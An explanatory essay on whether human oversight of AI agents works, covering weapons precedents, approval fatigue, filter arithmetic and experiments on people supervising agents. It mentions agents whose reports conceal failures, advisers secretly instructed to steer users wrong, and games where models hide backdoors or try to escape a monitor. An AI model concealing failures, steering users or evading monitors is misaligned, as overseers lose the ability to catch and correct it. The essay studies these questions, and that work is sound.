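# Does human-on-the-loop oversight work for advanced AI agents?

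## What human-on-the-loop oversight is and what it assumes

In human-on-the-loop oversight, an automated system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in to stop it. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it describes the middle of three levels of human control. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts, while one with a human out of the loop runs unsupervised. Companies and regulators now use the same terms for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools, such as running commands or sending messages. The person watching an agent has a veto, which is the power to block, stop or reverse what it does. Looking at where this arrangement was first used, and what it demanded of people there, helps in judging how effective this veto is when agents are faster than the supervisor, more numerous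 and in some fields more capable.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a weapon finds a target, selects it and attacks it. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch classified robotic weapons by the human's role in that cycle. An in-the-loop weapon delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires under the supervision of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does so without any human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch counted every out-of-the-loop weapon as "fully autonomous", along with any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is so limited that the human might as well be absent, so the on-the-loop category assumed from the beginning that the operator was able to supervise.

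The US Department of Defense, which wanted to field such weapons rather than ban them, drew nearly the same lines in Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. The 2023 version, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. The definition includes "operator-supervised" systems, which let an operator override the weapon but need nothing more from the operator after activation. (The 2012 text called them "human-supervised", a term Human Rights Watch (2013) matched to its own "human-on-the-loop".) A supervised weapon therefore still counts as autonomous, even though an operator can override it. Semi-autonomous weapons are a separate, less autonomous class that engages only targets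 an operator has selected, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates with having a human in the loop.

The January 2023 version of the directive still appears to be in force. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline passed in early September, but there were no public reports of a new version by early December.

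The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although people often suppose it does, as Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment can concern how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, without manual control of each engagement. People can therefore make many of the decisions before they switch the system on.

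A system's hardware doesn't determine whether its operator is on the loop or in the loop. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drone, which the defence company Anduril has marketed as having an operator "on the loop" because it can run a whole mission while a person watches. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call when the drone identifies a possible target, so in practice the operator is in the loop. With AI agents, the mismatch tends to run the other way, with oversight described as in the loop but on the loop in practice, for reasons discussed below.

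### Why missile defence used it, and how it failed there

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive allowed a supervised weapon to choose its own targets in local defence of manned bases, vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but never to target people. A saturation attack sends more missiles at once than the defenders can handle one by one. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, covers 30 kilometres in about 100 seconds. If ten arrive together and a person must approve each interception in turn, that person has at most ten seconds for each decision, and less once the interceptors' flight time is counted. Requiring approval would have meant losing the ship, so the directive kept some human control, where the alternative was none, by letting the system fire while a person could halt it.

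The permission was narrow, and the human was never the only safeguard. The targets were incoming objects, the area was small, and a wrong interception would usually waste a missile. The current directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and it requires engagements to stay within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions. A system that cannot stay within those limits must break off the engagement or request input from the operator. Operators must have training and an interface they can readily understand. But the permission has widened. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 text does not require senior review for some supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles, provided the systems fire at equipment and not at people.

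The arrangement could fail even under these favourable conditions. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot is a US surface-to-air missile system with a highly automated mode for defending against missile attacks. The operators saw a track on a screen that the software had classified as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as theirs. The battery had queried the track electronically for identification and received no reply. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the operators had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them the classification was wrong.

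The board attributed the loss to several causes rather than one person's carelessness: classification criteria that were too broad, a probable fault in the Tornado's own identification equipment, and training that had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. On 2 April another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In a 2005 report on the system's record, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged that the operating protocol was largely automatic and suited to a heavy missile attack that never came. Coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, so even very rare misclassifications were likely to lead to a strike on a friendly aircraft eventually. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight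 and control of the system's major actions.

In the Tornado case, the battery's operators launched the missile themselves, so this was formally a human decision, closer to "in the loop" than "on the loop". It went wrong because the operators had little to go on except the machine's own classification. Requiring a person to approve an action does not by itself provide an independent check.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem twenty years earlier, in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate what they can and leave a person to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But someone who no longer does the work gets out of practice and loses track of what the system is doing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) restates the irony: the more the system can do, the less prepared its operator is when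 intervention matters most. It argues that early evidence extends the irony to people who supervise AI agents. This is a position paper, and much of that evidence concerns AI use in general rather than stopping an agent.

### Five conditions for a working veto

It is possible to say fairly exactly what the Patriot crew lacked. For a veto to prevent a harmful action, all of the following have to hold:

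1. The supervisor notices the action.
2. The supervisor understands it well enough to see that it is harmful.
3. There is time to act before the harm is done.
4. The supervisor has the authority to intervene and is willing to use it.
5. The system stops when told to.

The Patriot's operators met the first condition, because they were looking at the track, but not the second. They barely met the third, because they had a minute and no second source to consult. On the fourth, they had the authority to hold fire, but their training had made them less willing to use it. The fifth mattered only after the missile had launched, when they would have had seconds to change their minds.

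A veto works only if all five conditions hold, so its chance of working is the chance of noticing, times the chance of understanding given that one has noticed, and so on through all five. This product can never exceed its smallest factor. If every factor were, hypothetically, 0.9, the veto would work about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Improving one condition, say with a larger stop button, can leave the overall chance almost unchanged because the other four still limit it.

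The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it requires that overseers be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong), interpret outputs, intervene, and override, reverse or disregard what the system produces. These requirements cover noticing, understanding and stopping, but they don't mention time. Mitchell and colleagues complain more generally that governance frameworks barely address whether an overseer could realistically meet such demands at each decision point.

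### What the conditions mean for AI agents

Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, so it would not cover an agent that breaks into computers, even if a soldier were running it. People now apply the concept of human-on-the-loop oversight to software agents without the rules on testing and bounded engagement that originally came with it, and each of the five conditions takes a different form for software.

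Problems are harder to notice in an agent's work than in a single track on a screen because the work arrives as a long stream of reasoning text, tool calls, plans and intermediate results, where a file deletion may be one line among thousands. Mitchell and colleagues describe this stream as dense, rapidly generated and spread over components that can change or disappear.

The supervisor's understanding is limited because, as with the Patriot crew, much of what they know about the system comes from the system itself. An agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and its reports may conceal failures. It may also misstate what a tool returned, or invoke a tool that does not exist. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers coped by taking shortcuts. They treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was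 correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are sensible in ordinary cases but fail in the cases where the supervisor needs to use the veto.

The supervisor of an agent is often its user, who has the authority to close the program at any time but may be reluctant to do so. The user wants the task finished, and every interruption delays their own work, whereas the Patriot's operators had no stake in the missile's task. Mitchell and colleagues call being both user and overseer a dual role, and the two roles conflict.

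A stop button usually ends the agent's process, but it does not recall a message already sent or a payment already made, and it may not stop jobs that the agent has started on other machines. Software has an advantage over missiles in that some actions can be reversed. For example, a programmer can sometimes restore an earlier version of a file, but only if somebody has kept it. The remaining condition, enough time to intervene, depends on how fast the agents work and how many there are.

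### Permission prompts and stop buttons

People supervise agents in two main ways, which differ in what happens when the person does nothing. With a permission prompt, the agent requests approval for a single action before carrying it out, and the action does not happen if the user ignores the request. This is human-in-the-loop in form. Watching a running agent with a stop button available is human-on-the-loop, because the agent's actions go ahead unless the user intervenes. An inattentive user delays the agent in the first arrangement but may let it delete a database in the second. Products commonly mix the two, requiring approval for some kinds of command and running others freely, so one person may switch between the two roles within a minute.

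Some writers include the second arrangement in their definition of an AI agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that selects and takes actions towards a goal "without a human approving each action". Under that definition, software that asked for approval before every step would not be an agent. The definition is stricter than most, but it reflects what people buy agents for.

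In theory, the prompt is the safer design because it makes the action wait, which guarantees the third condition. In practice, it becomes less effective with use. When an agent asks often, users often approve, and nearly always rightly, since most requests are harmless, so they learn that reading the requests is wasted effort. This decline in attention from approving many similar requests is called approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues connect it to a familiar finding in psychology that people handle routine decisions with quick, automatic judgement and do not easily switch to slow, deliberate judgement in the middle of a task. Anchoring adds to the problem, because people agree more readily with a machine's decision if they see it before forming their own, and a prompt presents the agent's proposal first. Measuring how often users approve requires records from deployed agents.

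Requiring approval protects people because nothing happens if the user doesn't respond. That protection is lost once approval becomes a habit, since the user clicks and the action proceeds much as it would have with nobody there. This is the reverse of the Altius drone's case, because the system is labeled in-the-loop but the human is in practice close to out of the loop. Habitual approval can also be weaker than real monitoring. Someone watching a run with a stop button can choose where to look and follow the work as a whole, while the habitual approver sees one action at a time, at moments the agent picks, and uses up attention on forty trivial requests before reaching the one that needs it. The clicks also leave a record of consent, which an employer or a developer may later take as proof that a person had checked.

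## Arguments that the veto becomes nominal, and the defence of it as a backstop

Critics expect the human veto over AI agents to become nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but seldom changes what the agents do. They argue that agents act too fast, that there are too many of them for a person to follow, or that the supervisor can no longer tell good work from bad. Defenders can accept that a person watching alone would miss most problems and still value the veto as a backstop, a last check that catches some of what other safeguards miss. Much therefore depends on whether organisations keep those other safeguards strong once they have a human supervisor.

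### Speed

A supervisor has to notice an action, understand it and stop it, and each of these takes time. The veto works only if the total is shorter than the time from the start of the action until its harm becomes irreversible:

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(stop) < *t*(irreversible)

The time a supervisor needs to intervene depends mainly on how fast people read and react, which hardly changes, while the time available shrinks as agents get faster. Suppose an agent can delete a company's customer records in two seconds. Its supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice the command, 40 to work out that the records are the live ones, and 5 to press stop. The veto comes 63 seconds too late, and a supervisor who was twice as fast would still be about 30 seconds late.

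*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines incidents in which AI systems working for people went wrong. Systems with little autonomy usually left no chance to intervene, because the output reached its audience in the same step that produced it. An agent's work runs over many steps and could leave room for a veto, but in these incidents the opportunity passed before anyone could use it. The incidents show that dividing work into steps doesn't guarantee time to intervene. They cannot show how often supervisors do stop an agent in time, since a run that someone halted early is unlikely to become an incident.

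The best reply is that engineers can lengthen the time before an agent's action becomes irreversible. If the company keeps deleted records for 30 days, a deletion becomes irreversible after a month instead of after two seconds. A bank can hold an agent's payments for an hour. A software company can release an agent's change to 1% of its customers first. This doesn't protect that 1%, but it gives the supervisor time to stop the change before it reaches everyone else.

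Delays hold up work, though, and a company that finds them annoying will be tempted to remove them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes a way to hold up less work. Software identifies which of the agent's planned steps depend on the action awaiting approval and lets the agent continue with the others. An agent arranging a business trip could draft the agenda while it waits for someone to approve the flight payment. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points to a more radical design, in which the machine stops itself and then calls a person to decide whether to resume, a decision that is seldom urgent. Certified flight-control systems already go further and override the pilot.

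Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that tools such as kill switches and rollbacks will work well for agents. What they call a kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so somebody has to list those events beforehand, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may do harm that nobody listed. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once an agent has taken an irreversible action. Their point about kill switches counts against automatic triggers more than against a person with a stop button, who can react to something nobody foresaw but again has little time to act. Their point about rollbacks is harder to answer, because no undo function can retrieve confidential data that a stranger has copied. When an action could have irreversible effects like this, a company can't rely on somebody watching the agent, but it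 can require approval beforehand or withhold the permission altogether.

Stopping an agent also takes longer when it has started others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent directing others pass any shutdown signal on to them, and that every agent have a time limit so that one left without a director still shuts down. A veto also requires a system that accepts being stopped.

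### Volume

A person can monitor only so much activity in an hour, however many agents a company adds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that the volume of agents' activity leads to fatigue and automation bias, even in an organisation that has full control over its system.

In a hypothetical example, 20 agents each take 60 consequential actions an hour, or 1,200 in total. One reviewer can check 120 of them, one every 30 seconds, and picks them at random. The reviewer therefore sees 10% of the harmful actions. If the reviewer recognises half of those as harmful, and stops 80% of the recognised ones in time to prevent the damage, the reviewer stops 4% of all harmful actions (0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80).

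Defenders of the veto reply that humans should review suspicious actions rather than a random sample. An automated filter can screen all 1,200 actions and escalate only the suspicious ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement, which limits what agents may do without further authorisation and directs human attention to the decisions with the largest potential impact. If the filter escalates 60 actions an hour and these include 90% of the harmful ones, the share of harmful actions stopped rises to 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 36%. The table shows how that figure changes under other assumptions.

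| Situation | Harmful actions reviewed | Recognised | Stopped in time | Stopped overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks, no filter | 10% | 50% | 80% | 4% |
| Filter escalates 60 an hour | 90% | 50% | 80% | 36% |
| Same, but the filter misses most harmful actions | 20% | 50% | 80% | 8% |
| Same filter, but an inattentive reviewer | 90% | 10% | 80% | 7% |
| Same filter, but 80 agents | 45% | 50% | 80% | 18% |
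| Same filter, and escalated actions wait for approval | 90% | 50% | 100% | 45% |

The ninefold improvement comes entirely from the assumption that the filter finds 90% of the harmful actions. An agent that spread a harmful task over many innocent-looking steps might get most of it past the filter, and the benefit would largely disappear.

The result also depends on the reviewer still recognising half of the harmful actions they see, and that share could rise or fall. With 60 actions an hour, the reviewer has a minute for each, twice as long as before. But if only two of the 1,200 actions are harmful, about 58 of the 60 escalated ones are false alarms, and the reviewer may start approving actions by habit. If the share recognised fell to 10%, the filter would achieve little.

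Adding agents brings the volume problem back. With 80 agents, a filter that escalates the same 5% of actions sends 240 an hour to a reviewer who can check 120. Holding the escalated actions until the reviewer approves them helps more than filtering alone, because the reviewer can then stop everything they recognise as harmful. This returns the company to human-in-the-loop approval for those few actions, while the agents do the rest without waiting for approval.

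Even a perfect filter would only raise the figure from 36% to 40% if nothing else changed. Any further increase would depend on what the reviewer can recognise.

### Competence and scalable oversight

A supervisor cannot veto an error they cannot recognise. Having more time and fewer actions to review helps a rushed supervisor, but not one who lacks the knowledge to spot the error, just as someone who can't read Finnish won't find the bad clause in a Finnish contract however long they look. As agents outdo their supervisors in more fields, supervisors could end up recognising, and so stopping, almost none of the errors that matter.

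This worry motivates research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to let people supervise AI systems on work they cannot reliably judge unaided. These methods often use other AI systems to help the human supervisors. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, made the term known. It dealt with work that is too expensive for people to check often, but researchers now also apply the term to work that is too difficult for people to check.

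The hope that AI can help supervisors rests on checking being easier than doing. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Each side points out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge only has to decide whether those flaws are real. In a simpler version for agents, a second model would read a long code change and flag the one line that sends customers' addresses to an outside server, so that the supervisor could check it. This helps less when the error isn't in any particular line, such as when a whole plan rests on a subtly wrong idea, or when the second model makes the same mistake.

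The obvious objection is that somebody now has to check the monitor. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, raised it in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay published on X in October 2026. He recommends using models to test one another but warns that a company can end up with one opaque model watching another, which he calls "nested black boxes". Adding monitors doesn't necessarily help. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If they have the same blind spots, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data, 10% still get through.

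A company can partly address this problem by planting known errors to measure a monitor's performance, since the monitor has a narrower job than the agent it watches. These tests are little help in judging how well it catches kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Nadella wants companies to use more than one model, so that none has to verify its own work, and to use controls outside the model to limit what it can access and do. For example, ordinary software can block all payments above a set sum without relying on any model's judgement. The chain of checkers has to end in a control like this, which a person can inspect without AI. The filter in the volume example would probably be an AI monitor too, so the reply to the volume argument also depends on solving this problem.

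### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

In the usual version of the competence argument, agents improve while the supervisor's skill stays fixed. Mitchell and colleagues, who extend Bainbridge's irony of automation to agents, argue that the supervisor's skill declines. They worry especially about beginners, since someone who learns a job with an agent at hand may never become able to check the agent's work.

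They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate models, and tired users approve whatever reads fluently. Even if no developer intends it, training may then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make later users less likely to look closely.

The evidence for all this is suggestive. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is very different from failing to stop a harmful command. The feedback loop is a hypothesis about how several known effects might combine.

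Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to improve oversight. Supervisors could record their own view before they see the agent's, which counters anchoring, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so that the supervisor judges them as a whole. Employers could rotate people between tasks, plant known errors and give a break to anyone who misses them, and make sure that the person approving an output does not benefit from its approval. Rotation and planted errors don't rely on tired people noticing that they are tired. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some of the proposals have drawbacks. Tracking how long people spend on each review is workplace surveillance, and early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

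Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while tracking a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The difference between the tools is real, but the evidence covers too short a period to rule out adaptation.

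Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The critics partly agree, and several of their own proposals are tools of this kind. But an explanation helps only a supervisor who is still able and willing to read it critically, and it can be wrong or anchor the supervisor's judgement. No interface prevents fatigue during a long session or gives supervisors expertise they lack.

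Others think that well-aligned models will make human oversight obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated. They also doubt that training on users' preferences could produce such models, because users prefer fluent and agreeable outputs even when those outputs make them less sceptical.

### The veto as a backstop

Most of these arguments count against relying on the veto alone. Suppose a company's other safeguards, such as restricted permissions and automated filters, stop 90 of every 100 harmful actions. A reviewer who stops 36% of the remaining ten reduces the number that get through to 6.4. Even a reviewer who stops 4% reduces it to 9.6, which may justify the reviewer's salary if a single harmful action can cost millions. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the actions that get past the other safeguards are probably the hardest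 for a person to spot.

Nadella argues for this kind of layered protection in his essay. He wants companies to treat advanced models as they treat powerful insiders, who may make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control without being malicious. He says companies should assume that a model is compromised and contain it from the start, and that an authorised person "should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task", like someone with an emergency brake. He also calls for continuous testing, independent audits and tamper-proof records of every meaningful action. The arguments from speed and volume show that people will often fail to stop a model in time, but not that the ability to stop it is useless. Nadella has a commercial interest here, since Microsoft sells tools for managing agents, including Entra Agent ID, which Blycha and colleagues mention.

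Human oversight has a similar role in the EU's AI Act. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight should reduce risks, "in particular where such risks persist" despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Providers must build these systems so that a person can halt them in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

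Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the amending regulation of July 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas, which according to the European Commission include employment, education and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products such as lifts and toys. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

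Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act does not necessarily class an agent as high-risk, so many agents may never come under Article 14. They also criticise the article's assumptions that a person can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that it is technically possible to halt or reverse the agent's actions. Finally, they note that the company providing a system must design or specify oversight measures, but the Act does not clearly oblige the company using it to put those measures into practice.

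### False security and misplaced blame

The backstop calculation assumed that the other safeguards stay as strong as they were. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, gives reasons to doubt that. He surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, such as a judge overseeing a program that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Yet the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because human oversight seems to address the objections to them.

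Relaxing other safeguards even slightly can cancel out the benefit of a backstop, and the weaker the veto, the less relaxation this takes. Suppose managers feel reassured by the reviewer who stops 36%, and relax the other safeguards from stopping 90 of every 100 harmful actions to stopping 80. Of the 20 that remain, 12.8 get through, more than the ten that would have got through with the stricter safeguards and no reviewer. With the reviewer who stops 4%, relaxing the safeguards from 90 to 89 is enough to let more than ten through.

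Green also objects that if a person formally made or approved the decision, the vendor and the agency can hold that person responsible for the algorithm's mistakes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal analysis by Fink that warns of the same danger under Article 14, where the overseer may become a "liability sponge" for failures they could not realistically have prevented. Nadella instead puts the responsibility on the organisation that uses a model, and says that a provider's assurances do not remove it. His position protects the frontline employee better than the agencies Green describes do, but it also suits a company that supplies AI to others.

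Green wrote about people judging single predictions, which is a different task from supervising an agent. But his argument about false security applies wherever institutions treat a supervisor as protection without checking that the supervisor provides any. He doesn't want governments to abandon human oversight. He proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency justify in writing why it is appropriate, give evidence that the planned oversight works, and wait for public review and approval. For AI agents, the equivalent would be to measure how many harmful actions a supervisor stops before relaxing other safeguards because a supervisor is present.

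## Experiments on people supervising AI agents

The largest test of how many harmful actions a human supervisor stops comes from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which people caught about one dangerous command in seven. The trial supported the company's decision, announced in August 2026, to replace most of the agent's permission prompts with an automated check by default. Smaller experiments help explain why people caught so few and show whether better interfaces or help from other AI systems would raise the number.

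### One dangerous prompt in a session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

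Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a model that decides whether to block each action an agent attempts. The testers' catch rate, meaning the share of dangerous commands they blocked, was 13.6%, against 89% for the classifier. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
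|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person can improve on the classifier only by catching some of the 116 commands it allowed. Testers caught six of them, so the two together would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. If the testers had caught 13.6% of those 116, as they did overall, they would have stopped about 16. Because six is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Even 11% is below the testers' 15% catch rate on commands the classifier blocked, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

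The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue would explain only part of the failure, since testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Showing people fewer prompts might keep their block rate closer to 17%, which is still low.

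The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have approved commands that would alarm an engineer whose own database was at risk. They also knew about the evaluation, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was arguing for its automated mode, and its article does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the trial. Without that figure, the classifier's catch rate is hard to judge, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

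### Deference on judgement calls

An agent can lead professionals to a conclusion even when they work closely with it for an hour and presumably read what it writes, which testers who click through prompts may not do. In October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, reported a randomised trial, also from Anthropic, in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to study invented data about a farming cooperative. All of them practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme helped the cooperative's farms, and then recommend expanding it or ending it.

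Before reaching a final recommendation, the analysts had to make four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour on each decision and on the final recommendation. The agent made an honest case for its assigned side, and the analysts did not know the side had been assigned.

The analysts chose the agent's option on 86% of the four decisions, where chance would give 50%. The agent's support therefore raised the share of analysts choosing an option by 72 percentage points. Its direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent may have influenced the recommendation through the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations,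 compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A supervisor who checked only the final recommendation could have missed most of this influence.

Herdagdelen and colleagues found that when analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An analyst's signature on such a recommendation would be poor evidence that the analyst had made an independent judgement.

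Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, adds that on 39% of the decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. He also points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering late gives less protection against choosing an analysis to fit the data, but such a choice is unlikely to explain a 72-point effect. A more serious limit is that the researchers told the agent to take sides, which ordinary agents are not told to do. Ordinary agents do have leanings, though. Without an assigned side, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

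The trial shows that analysts deferred to the agent, but not that they were wrong to, because both options were defensible and accepting a competent colleague's advice is often sensible. The agent may have improved their work. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. All 50 analysts in the trial had an agent, so the coin flips did not randomize this comparison.

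A study by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues comes closer to testing whether people would defer in the same way to an agent that was wrong. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people rated their options in everyday financial and emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Advisers with a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option raised the odds of participants preferring such an option roughly five- to eightfold, yet at least three-quarters of participants still called them helpful. However, the study tested chatbots that advised people on purchases and quarrels, not agents working for professionals.

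Expertise may offer some protection when there is an error to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task down and scrutinise the agent's output. In the farming trial, by contrast, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, perhaps because neither option was a mistake an expert could have spotted.

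### Checking an agent's finished work

If supervisors miss errors because an agent's records are long and tedious, a better display should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses websites and runs code for a user.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once using the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's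 official website but decided to trust it.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements alongside the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a good plan and still get the answer wrong by misreading a page.

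For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the old interface to 77.1% with the new one, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The average time participants took to correctly identify an error fell from 271 seconds to 230. But when they missed an error, their average confidence in their judgement rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

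The averages in the study also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra correct judgements with the new interface came from accepting right answers. The new interface saved participants some time, but it made them more confident when they missed an error and didn't help them catch more errors, which is what someone responsible for stopping a faulty agent needs to do.

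These results are imprecise because so few people took part. The range of plausible values for the time saved includes zero, and the range for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. The researchers also wrote the annotations by hand, so an automated version might do worse. Participants could use a browser freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

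The catch rate of 13 out of 24 (54%) is close to the 50% assumed for the reviewer in the volume example, and four times the rate in Anthropic's trial. But these participants knew their job was to judge the answers, and they had about five minutes for each. Supervisors of working agents usually see many more actions, with far fewer errors among them.

### Overseers weaker than the system

Testing oversight of a system that outclasses its overseer is hard to do with people, so Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used weaker AI models as the overseers. An overseer, which they call a Guard, plays against an often stronger model called a Houdini that tries to defeat oversight. They used four games:

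- In Mafia, five Guards try to work out through discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others.
- In Debate, the method described earlier, a Guard takes the place of the human judge.
- In Backdoor Code, a Guard inspects a program in which a Houdini may have hidden a malicious function.
- In Wargames, a Houdini role-plays an AI trying to escape from its developer, while a Guard plays the monitor.

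The researchers scored the models with Elo ratings, which come from chess and convert a difference in points into a chance of winning:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*(Houdini) − *E*(Guard)) / 400))

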